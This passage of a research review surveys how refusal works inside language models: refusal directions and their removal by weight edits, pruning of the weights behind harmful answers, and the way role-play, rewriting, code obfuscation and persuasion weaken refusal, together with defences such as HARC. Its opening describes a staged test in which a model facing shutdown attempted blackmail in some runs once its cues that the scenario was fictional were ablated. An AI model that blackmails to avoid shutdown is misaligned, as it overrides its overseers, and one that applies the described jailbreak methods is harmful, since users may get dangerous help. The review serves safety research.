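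The researchers did not trace refusal to the J-space, but they tested a related kind of restraint. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and found evidence that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. While it read the emails, words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active in the J-space. When the researchers ablated the directions for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its restraint therefore depended partly on information about the context, namely that the situation was artificial. The model still declined in the other 167 runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising this was not the only cause.

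### From one refusal direction to many components

Early evidence suggested that refusal has a very simple mechanism. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found in each a single direction that controlled refusal. Removing this direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

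They also made the ablation permanent by editing every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W.$$

After this edit, no component can write anything along the refusal direction $\hat r$. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of a standard set of harmful requests without its default system prompt, but still only 22.6% when that prompt, which contains safety guidelines, was included. Llama-2 therefore probably had another route to refusal that text in the prompt could activate. The edited Qwen 7B, by contrast, complied with more than 70% with or without its system prompt. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the two system prompts did not fully explain this difference.

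Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for their eleven sets of refusals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Ablating the safety direction removed most safety refusals but left many refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests. One direction can therefore control how often a model refuses without being the whole mechanism. Harmfulness and refusal also have separate directions.

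Some of the components are redundant. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) studied two models using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large set, many of them with recognisable meanings. They searched for features whose removal makes a model comply with a harmful request. In Llama-3.1 8B they found 110, but 77 of these were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. Removing all 110 made the model comply with about 70% of 861 harmful requests, compared with 43% when the inactive features were left in place. The inactive features are probably backups that become active when the features that normally produce the refusal are removed.

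Redundancy complicates the search for a safety module. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal circuits, which are small sets of neurons that can produce refusals when the rest are switched off. They tested three base models, which had only been pretrained and refused between 16% and 48% of the harmful requests in one dataset. In each model they found a circuit with less than 1% of the weights that refused all of those requests by itself, while the rest of the network refused none. But when they repeated the search on the same model, the circuits overlapped by only 26% on average, so no single set of neurons was the refusal mechanism.

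These circuits are specialised, but the method cannot show whether they are encapsulated. The researchers switched off only MLP neurons, so attention heads could still carry information from a story to the positions where the circuit works. The search also scored circuits only on refusing harmful requests, so a circuit that refused everything, including harmless requests, would score perfectly.

### Weights that support harmful answers

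These studies all concern how a model refuses. A jailbroken model must also be able to write the harmful answer, and this ability appears to have its own parts of the network. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, located these parts by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights.

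They first jailbroke each model and collected its harmful answers. For each weight $W_{ij}$ they then computed a score, averaged over these examples $x$:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model assigns the harmful answer a high probability. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$, where $I$ is the weight's score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The weights with the most negative scores contribute most to harmful answers. Many of them could also be important for ordinary writing, so the researchers computed similar scores on harmless instructions and kept every weight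 that ranked high on those.

They removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. They then tested the pruned models on new harmful requests under eight jailbreaks. One, called prefilling, supplies the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. Another disables refusal through a separate round of pruning. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and relevant its information was.

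The scores fell sharply in all three models. After prefilling, a pruned model would go back to refusing partway through its response. When the researchers had also disabled refusal, it often produced incoherent text. General abilities remained largely intact. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the pruned models refused harmless requests more often, including ordinary questions about personal finance.

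Two controls make the result more convincing. Removing the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect. The method also failed to separate factual knowledge from other abilities, so it does not find a dedicated part for every ability. Orgad and colleagues claim only that harmful answers depend on these weights. The weights are not a complete mechanism, because a model that keeps only them stops working.

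The same weights contribute to many kinds of harmful answers. The researchers identified weights from one category of harm, such as malware, pruned them, and tested the model on another category, such as hate speech, after excluding requests that belonged to both. Pruning for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others. The weights for malware and physical harm also overlapped considerably, whereas a harmful category and a trivia task shared almost no important weights.

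This separation seems to come mostly from alignment training, in which developers train a model to behave safely. In base models, pruning that reduced harmful answers generally weakened other abilities in proportion, while in aligned models it could reduce harmful answers with little effect on other abilities. The researchers could trace the change in OLMo-3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from successive stages of training. In the early stages, the separation disappeared once they disabled refusal. It began to remain with refusal disabled when training started to use preferences between better and worse answers. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that extra training of any kind might contribute. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit alignment training, showed no separation with refusal disabled, so learning to follow instructions is not enough.

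A model can lose the ability to produce harmful answers and still recognise harm. The researchers applied their method to four abilities and found largely distinct weights for each: producing a harmful answer, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harmful requests. Pruning the weights for harmful answers left the other three abilities mostly intact, although the model tended to refuse even to explain or classify a request until prefilling got it past the refusal. Damage to either producing or refusing also left the other in place. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as strong evidence that two functions rely on different parts.

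Even a double dissociation doesn't show encapsulation, because the weights that detect harm could be separate from all the others while their output still depends on every persona and argument in the prompt. The pruned models' resistance to eight jailbreaks isn't a sign of encapsulation either. Their answers stayed mostly harmless in every context because pruning had damaged their ability to write harmful ones, which is different from having a judgement about harm that context cannot change.

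### Why weights and subspaces give different answers

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict these results in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They found no linear subspace specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. A linear subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, containing all the combinations of a few directions.

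Researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the directions that accounted for most of the change. If these directions held the model's safety training, protecting them during later fine-tuning might keep the model safe. To test this, they fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along these directions. This preserved more of both the improvement in mathematics and the increase in harmfulness than using random directions did. Changes along the alignment directions evidently have large effects whatever the training is for. The researchers also removed these directions from a weight change produced by fine-tuning on mixed data, and mathematical skill and harmfulness fell together. Results were similar for models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

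This is compatible with what Orgad and colleagues found, because a small set of weights can span many directions. For example, adding the same amount to each diagonal weight of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix changes only 0.1% of the weights. But the change is spread equally over 1,000 directions, so any ten of them capture just 1% of it. A search for a few main directions can therefore miss a scattered set of important weights. A change along a single direction can also alter all million weights, so a search for individual weights can miss an important direction.

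The two teams also looked for different things. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights that harmful answers depend on, and deliberately excluded those important for harmless tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for the directions in which training moves the weights, and alignment training teaches a model much more than safety. A defence that filters later fine-tuning through a "safety subspace" would probably weaken both useful and harmful learning, but this does not rule out a defence that targets individual weights.

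Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts and found that both occupied largely the same subspaces. Activations on two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with activations on mathematics problems. But sets of activations can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose every harmful prompt scores +2 along some direction, every harmless prompt scores −2, and all other values are zero. Both sets lie on the same line, so their subspaces overlap completely, yet a threshold at zero separates them perfectly. The result is therefore compatible with a refusal direction and with successful probes for harmfulness.

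### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety quickly. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 7B on a dataset that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 74% to 81%, and its average harmfulness score rose from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training Llama-3.2 1B on harmful answers alone raised its harmfulness score from 2.80 to 4.07. Fine-tuning can also undo pruning. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models largely recovered the ability to give harmful answers after training on a few harmful examples, which suggests that much of the underlying knowledge had survived. However, some of the answers had the form of harmful instructions without usable content.

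Alignment training also keeps changing which parts of the network refusal depends on. Yu and colleagues tracked a refusal circuit in Llama-3 8B through successive checkpoints, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% at the start to 78% after 20 checkpoints. A developer who finds the refusal circuit in one version can't assume that the next version uses the same neurons.

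All of this is diachronic penetration, so it isn't evidence against encapsulation. Resistance to fine-tuning wouldn't be evidence for encapsulation either, since a persona in the prompt might still override a mechanism that survives fine-tuning. Fine-tuning replaces the stored rules the mechanism applies, so developers need to repeat any test of encapsulation on the fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly on unrelated, harmless requests, an effect called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues studied this effect with three kinds of training data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They used answers from a fine-tuned model to identify the weights that contribute to the misaligned behaviour, removed those weights from the original model, and then fine-tuned the pruned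 model.

The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice, but they misbehaved substantially less on other subjects. In most cases, pruning the weights identified from one kind of bad advice also reduced the spread of misbehaviour from another, so the three kinds partly share a mechanism. This mechanism differs from the one behind harmful answers, because pruning the weights for harmful answers did not prevent emergent misalignment. Random pruning did not prevent it either.

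What an ordinary model learns about medicine in fine-tuning can change how it behaves on every other subject. Removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning blocks much of this influence. But this influence comes through training, and the experiment does not show whether the same weights also help a persona or an argument in the prompt change the model's behavior.

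## How role-play and framing weaken refusal

Researchers have found that context can make a model less likely to recognize that a request is harmful, or less likely to refuse a request it recognizes as harmful. Role-play mainly has the second effect, while attacks that reword or disguise a request can also make the model less likely to recognize the harm.

### Where harmfulness and refusal appear

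Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when they removed the marker tokens that follow the user's message. The models still processed every word of each request, so refusal seemed to form at the marker tokens rather than at the words of the request.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues used plain requests with no jailbreak and compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last marker token before the reply. At each position they located two clusters, one of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it answered. They then looked at the model's mistakes, because only in those does a harmful request get answered or a harmless one get refused. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster at the last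 token of the request, but closer to the harmless cluster at the last marker token. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the request therefore mainly reflect whether it is harmful, and activations at the last marker token mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

The difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the request gives a harmfulness direction, and the corresponding difference at the marker token gives a refusal direction. The two are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so that test doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model replied "No" for a request about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness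 direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

The unchanged "No" is weak evidence on its own, because a refusal direction might also favour that word. For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the model's reply from "Certainly" to "No". This is more informative, because a harm signal would have favoured "Certainly". The refusal direction evidently pushes the model towards words of refusal, even when those words deny that the request is harmful.

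Jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but some kinds left the harm signal strong. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build Latent Guard, a classifier that uses the model's activations to detect only whether a request is harmful. It flagged 75% of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken the model Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, flagged 17.8%. The harm signal was therefore often present when the model complied.

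An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), suggested that recognition of harm fails more often. They found that several types of jailbreak substantially weakened a harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. They checked their harmfulness direction by showing that adding it makes a model refuse harmless questions. A pure refusal direction would pass the same check, so it is unclear how much of the loss was in recognition.

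### Measuring the loss under role-play

Chowdhury and colleagues separated the two steps for role-play in particular. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 920 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. They placed each request inside four wrappers that present it as part of a professional or historical analysis. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the requests without a wrapper, depending on the model and the test set, and 0% to 10.4% with one, averaged over the four wrappers.

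To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers took the requests that a model refused when plain and divided them into those it answered inside the wrapper and those it still refused. For each group they averaged the activations over the words of the request and subtracted the average for the harmless counterparts. They did the same at the marker tokens that open the reply. Let $r$ be the resulting difference for plain requests and $\delta$ the difference for wrapped ones. The score is

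$$\rho(\delta \mid r) = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\langle \delta, r \rangle$ is the dot product and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that harmful and harmless requests differ as much along the original direction as they did without the wrapper, and a score of 0 means that they no longer differ along it. In an invented example, if $r$ is (3, 4) and $\delta$ is (3, 3), the score is (9 + 12) / 25 = 0.84. If $\delta$ shrinks to (1, 0), the score falls to 3 / 25 = 0.12.

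The actual scores were close to these. On AdvBench, in the last quarter of the layers of three models, when role-play overcame refusal, the harm signal kept 0.75 to 0.80 of its plain strength at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the models still refused, it kept 0.74 to 0.83 at the request and 0.26 to 0.30 at the start of the answer. The signal's strength at the request therefore hardly distinguished the requests that got through from those that didn't. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. The fourth model, Qwen3, refused nothing inside the wrappers, so there were no refusals to compare.

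A low score can mean that the difference has shrunk or that it has changed direction. Both happened at the start of the answer. On AdvBench, the difference there shrank to 17–29% of its plain length in the three models, and its cosine similarity with the plain difference was only 0.35 to 0.53. At the request, the difference kept at least 88% of its length.

These scores don't show that recognition is encapsulated, for three reasons. First, part of each wrapper comes after the request, and the causal mask prevents that part from affecting the request's activations, so the architecture guarantees some of the stability. Second, the score compares harmful with harmless requests inside the same wrapper, so it wouldn't change if a wrapper lowered the harm signal of both by the same amount, even though that could take a request below the threshold for refusal. Third, the scores were 0.75 to 0.80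 rather than 1. The words of the request were identical with and without the wrapper, so the text before them had moderately altered how the model represented them.

Some of the change in Llama and Qwen could come from the system message, because their plain prompts included a one-line system message and their wrapped prompts didn't. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so its plain and wrapped prompts differed only in the wrapper. Its scores still showed the pattern: 0.80 at the request, 0.11 at the start of the answer, and 0.26 at the start of the answer when the model still refused. The missing message can't explain the fall in refusals, because the same researchers also found a large fall in an experiment that treated the system message the same way throughout.

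### Persona, scenario and instructions together

In that experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and a suffix containing the task, the rules and the format of the reply. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 requests. The table gives average percentages across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. The remaining replies, such as safe discussion or empty answers, were neither refusals nor harmful help.

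| Text added to the request | Refused | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 13.9 |
| Persona | 73.3 | 17.7 |
| Scenario | 64.0 | 19.3 |
| Suffix | 64.6 | 26.4 |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6 | 50.5 |
| Persona and suffix | 40.3 | 50.9 |
| Scenario and suffix | 23.7 | 65.8 |
| All three | 4.4 | 80.2 |

A persona alone reduced refusals by less than 5 percentage points, but adding one to a scenario reduced them by 40. A developer who tested personas, scenarios and reply instructions separately would conclude that refusal was fairly resistant to each, and would badly underestimate the effect of combining them. The set of contexts $C$ in the formal test therefore has to include combinations, whose number grows quickly with the number of components.

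The table also shows that a model can stop refusing without giving harmful help. Combining the scenario with a persona or with a suffix led to almost the same refusal rate, but harmful help was 15 points higher with the suffix, perhaps because the suffix asks for a concrete and complete answer.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Language models assigned most of the labels, and in the full set, which includes Qwen3, they marked about 16% of the replies as doubtful. Even if all the doubtful and ambiguous labels were wrong in the least favourable way, adding a scenario to a suffix, or a suffix to a scenario, would still increase harmful help. But the finding that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects might not hold.

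### Restoring refusal without changing the prompt

If the weakened signal at the start of the answer causes the model to comply, strengthening it should restore refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by adding $r - \delta$, the part of the difference that the wrapper had removed, to the activations at the marker tokens. In Llama, the best setting made the model refuse every request that role-play had led it to comply with, under all four wrappers. In the opposite test, they removed the direction of $r$ from plain requests, and in one case the model stopped refusing 96.8% of them.

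These results show that activations at the start of the answer can control refusal, but not how well the repair would work in practice. The researchers chose the best of many layers and strengths, and tested each edit on the same requests they had used to compute it. The repair was also unreliable in Qwen3, where it raised refusals by 99.2 percentage points under one wrapper and by 0.2 under another.

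In a later set of edits, tested on separate requests, the researchers took prompts that combined a scenario with a suffix and shifted the activations towards their average without the scenario. Harmful help fell by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model, but refusals of the harmless counterparts rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The edit adds the same vector to every request, so it makes the model more likely to refuse in general without restoring its ability to refuse the right requests. At least in Gemma, users lose less than the rise in refusals would imply, because under one wrapper over 80% of its replies to the harmless requests were already repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant before the edit.

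Copying activations from a run of the same request without the scenario can be more selective. In Llama, under one wrapper, the researchers copied the outputs of three attention heads in one layer into the run with the scenario. Help with harmful requests fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4. One likely reason is that the copied outputs differ between requests, so they can carry information about whether the request is harmful. Copying the outputs of randomly chosen heads had no comparable effect.

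The reverse swap had a weaker effect. Putting the heads' outputs from the run with the scenario into the run without it increased harmful help by 20.5 points, so the scenario must also affect the answer through other components. The suffix works partly through different components from the scenario, since its largest effect was in an MLP in an earlier layer. The researchers also tested whether the three heads respond to instructions to carry out an activity rather than analyse it. The results changed with the wording, so what the heads detect is still unknown.

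The weakening between the request and the answer also occurs in a larger model and with machine-generated prompts. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, one wrapper reduced refusals from 95.0% to 64.8%, and the requests that got through scored 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the answer. Role-play prompts generated by another program showed the same pattern in three models. Letting Qwen3 reason before it answered helped little, and it still gave harmful help for 91% of the wrapped AdvBench requests.

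### When recognition fails too

Role-play leaves the harmful request explicit, but attacks that reword it can make the harm signal itself disappear. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three classes of attack on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, looking only at attacks that succeeded. Like Zhao and colleagues, it measured harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the marker tokens after it.

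In Llama, persona framing left the harm signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal, as Chowdhury and colleagues also found. Semantic rewriting, in which another model rephrases the request until the target model complies, pushed the harm signal below its level for harmless prompts. Code obfuscation, which hides the request inside a programming task, suppressed both signals, so the prompt looked much like a harmless one. Qwen showed similar but less distinct patterns.

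In the rewriting prompts, the refusal signal was active, yet the model still complied. This result does not fit a simple chain from recognition to refusal. The decision to refuse therefore depends on more than a score along a single direction, measured before the answer begins.

Role-play moderately weakens the harm signal even when the words of the request stay the same, so recognition is penetrable in the strict sense. Its largest failures, however, come from rewriting or obfuscating the request itself, and isolating a detector from the surrounding story would not prevent those. Whether they count as penetration depends on how we define the request. If it is the information the user wants, they do count, because changing only its presentation changes the verdict. If it is a particular string of words, the attacker has supplied a different input, and even a perfectly encapsulated detector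 could fail on it.

Recognition can also return after the model has started to answer. Chua and colleagues computed a second pair of directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of replies, ablating the refusal direction to get harmful replies. They then measured the harm and refusal signals while jailbroken models were writing. Under persona framing and semantic rewriting, both signals rose to about the level of ordinary harmful answers. Under code obfuscation, both signals rose only moderately, and in Llama the refusal signal became negative in the late layers.

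This recovery is less surprising given that each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so an openly harmful answer may follow a disguised request. The results also overstate the signal somewhat, because the researchers measured it for each class of attack at the token where it peaked.

When the signal returns, the model usually continues anyway. Chua and colleagues suggest that by then the prompt has already committed it to complying. Experiments on a different attack, prefilling, support the idea that timing matters. Kwon (2026) found in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that strengthening the harm signal early in the answer restored many refusals in a small model, but doing so later restored very few. A model without safety training showed the same dependence on the opening words. Models may therefore struggle to stop mostly because language models generally tend to continue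 a text as it began. In role-play, unlike prefilling, the model writes its own opening, so the comparison is indirect.

### Coupling as an alternative to isolation

Chua and colleagues propose to address this weakness by tying refusal more closely to the model's recognition of harm, rather than by isolating refusal from the story. Their method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), fine-tunes a model so that its harm and refusal signals activate together. An attack could then no longer suppress refusal while leaving the harm signal intact.

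The method measures each signal as the cosine similarity between an activation and the relevant direction. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the harm signal at the last token of the request and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the refusal signal at the marker token. For a harmful prompt, the training loss is

$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with the margin $m$ set to 0.5. If a harmful prompt has a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1, its loss is 0 + 0.4, and training can reduce it only by raising the refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the loss is

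$$L_b = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}),$$

which penalises either signal for being positive. The same losses apply to activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that harm the model recognises only while writing can still lead it to refuse.

The training objective has two more terms. One teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts, and the other, which counts ten times as much, penalises changes to its answers to harmless prompts. Training adjusts a small set of added weights, about 1% of the total in Llama. The method remeasures the directions every 200 steps because training gradually moves them.

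$L_h$ is the sum of two separate penalties, so nothing in it makes one signal depend on the other. The coupling is indirect because the model learns to activate both signals on the same prompts. After training, the harm and refusal directions were much more closely aligned in the layers the method targeted. Prompts with persona framing or semantic rewriting also moved to where plain harmful prompts lie, with both signals active.

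Chua and colleagues tested the models on four attacks: semantic rewriting, persuasion, a fictional scenario and code obfuscation. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call this score the attack success rate, although it doesn't measure the share of attacks that succeeded. Across the four attacks, the average score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen. For the fictional scenario, the closest of the four to role-play, it fell from 0.245 to 0.010 in Llama and from 0.637 to 0.010 in Qwen. The researchers did not report scores for the persona attack from their earlier analysis.

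Coupling accounts for only part of the improvement. A version trained without the coupling losses still learned to write refusals while preserving its answers to harmless prompts. On the three attacks compared, it achieved about 70% of HARC's total reduction in attack scores in Llama and about half in Qwen. HARC stands out more clearly for not increasing refusals overall. On a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate fell from 10.9% to 3.5% and Qwen's from 9.1% to 2.6%. Preference training gave Llama an attack score of 0.067, lower than HARC's, but made it refuse 48.8% of those questions. General abilities changed little under HARC. In versions of the two models with 70 and 72 billion weights, attack scores also fell sharply, although the larger Qwen refused more harmless requests than before.

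Code obfuscation remained the hardest attack to defend against. Its score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen, and the activations for its prompts stayed close to those for harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues argue that this happened because the loss can only amplify an existing harm signal. The formula doesn't seem to support this, because a cosine changes fastest when the two vectors are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the training data did not include the attack's prompts, so the method had to rely on whatever the model already detected in them.

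In either case, coupling refusal to recognition protects refusal only as far as recognition works. Even if the link were perfect, a story could prevent a refusal by weakening the harm signal, so refusal would be exactly as penetrable as recognition. Coupling helps when recognition is more robust than refusal, as it is under role-play, but it does not achieve non-interference, because every path from the story to the answer remains open.

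Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested a simpler way to force the link between detecting harm and refusing. They used a probe to detect harmful prompts and, whenever it fired, added the refusal direction throughout the reply. In Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, this reduced the success rate of one class of attack from 98% to 5%. But it worked no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe fired, so the protection came from the detector and not from how it was connected to refusal.

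HARC is also easy to remove for anyone who can retrain the model. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama to its original behaviour, whereas another defence, which changes activations more broadly, remained partly effective until about 400. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against prompts designed by attackers who know how it works, or on closed models or models that accept images. They also leave open the case where an attack hides the harm in both the prompt and the model's answer, leaving no harm signal at either position to trigger refusal.

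## Persuasion, long conversations and the model's values

A user can also try to talk a model out of a refusal by giving it reasons to comply or putting it under social pressure. Persuasion is the closest parallel to cognitive penetration in Pylyshyn's sense, because it works through the meaning of the text. When it succeeds, it may have changed the model's values, or only what the model says and does. A model's values here are whatever inside it ranks some actions above others and guides its choices, which doesn't imply that it has feelings. Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play mostly leaves the harm signal in place and weakens the link from that signal to refusal, and persuasion might work the same way.

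### Classic persuasion techniques

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's techniques for persuading people on GPT-4o mini. In 28,000 conversations, they asked the model to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. The techniques raised compliance from 33% to 72%. In one comparison, the model agreed to call the user a jerk 19% of the time when asked directly, and every time when the user had first got it to say "bozo".

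The same team tested newer models in a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned in writing before they answered. In each of 126,000 conversations, the researchers asked a model for help making one of six regulated substances. For each persuasion technique, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context. In one authority pair, both prompts include a famous scientist and a stranger, and differ only in which of them asks the question. Overall compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

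| Technique | Compliance with control (%) | Compliance with technique (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: a respected figure asks | 25 | 35 |
| Commitment: the model first grants an easier request | 47 | 83 |
| Liking: the user praises the model | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity: the user does the model a favour | 24 | 31 |
| Scarcity: time is running out | 54 | 63 |
| Social proof: others do the same | 57 | 76 |
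| Unity: the person asking is family | 23 | 45 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and technique, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The controls closely match the persuasive prompts for every technique except commitment, so length and format can't explain most of the increases. In the published example of commitment, the control is a single question, while the persuasive version adds an earlier question and the model's own helpful answer. Part of commitment's effect may come from models' general tendency to continue as they began.

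Compliance in the control conditions ranged from 19% to 57%, even though every control used the same models and substances. Differences in setting and wording unrelated to the techniques therefore changed compliance by up to 38 percentage points, slightly more than any technique did. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of the techniques.

They also chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied in a pilot test. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the result may not carry over to requests that models almost never grant. The effect was smaller in 2026, but the models and the requests had also changed, so this is not clear evidence that reasoning protects a model. The reasoning did sometimes identify the tactic. In one case, the model noted that the user was trying to "butter me up".

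None of this shows that the model's values changed. A famous scientist's request doesn't make a recipe less dangerous, and a model might comply while still representing the request as harmful. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) asked models for their moral judgements directly. They rated how wrong various acts were after the conversation had conveyed the user's role. The ratings varied with the role, but mostly for some of the acts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated killing at 99.5 on average, close to the maximum, with very little variation between roles.

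This suggests that the user's identity barely affects the judgement, but a rating so close to the top of the scale can hide changes in the judgement behind it. If that judgement is stronger than the scale can record, it could weaken considerably before the rating moved. The ratings that did change are also ambiguous, because a model may adapt what it says to its listener without evaluating the act differently.

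### Beliefs over a long conversation

Many conversations with models now run for hours or include long documents. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a long task, and then asked the same question again. They recorded both the view the model stated and the action it chose when each available action implied a position. A model that says it supports veganism, for example, might not choose a vegan restaurant.

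In some tasks, another model argued with the tested model for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and safety questions. GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases after a debate, and in 72.7% when the other model relied on relevant information. After a debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated view in 24.9% of cases but its behaviour in 40.0%. Stated views mostly shifted in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing in later ones. A developer who only asks a model for its opinions could therefore miss a change in its behaviour.

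These percentages probably overstate how easy the models are to persuade in general. Two models had disagreed on each of the safety questions at the start, and some answers may have changed by chance.

Models' stated positions also changed when no one was trying to persuade them. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of survey questions, and the changes tended to follow the politics of the text. Geng and colleagues then tested a smaller selection of conservative texts and questions. Grok 4 changed its position 90% of the time after reading the full text, and 83% to 90% of the time when up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to the question were masked. They concluded that the text's broader framing caused the changes more than specific information did.

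Their other test complicates this conclusion. When Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, its position still changed 77% of the time, and with 50 sentences the figure returned to 90%. The most relevant sentences and the rest of the text could each produce most of the effect alone. Masking 200 sentences in a text of up to 80,000 words also leaves plenty of argument in place. The experiment shows that the influence doesn't depend on a few key sentences, but it can't show whether the influence comes from the argument or the framing.

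Political surveys and tests of refusal would both miss some drift in a model's values. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) describes models that began to present morally doubtful conduct as simple realism after long, emotional stories about unfairness, though they rarely gave illegal instructions. The drift was stronger when the model spoke through a digital human with a face and a voice.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for such changes inside Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, using the activations at the word "yes" or "no". If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the true and false answers, the margin over a set of questions is

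$$M = \sum_{q} \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big].$$

A positive margin means true answers score higher overall, and a negative one means false answers do. The margin turned negative when a user said that it was "opposite day" and the model should answer everything wrongly. A similar probe for ethical answers reversed too. This is weak evidence of a change in values, because the probes may have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give.

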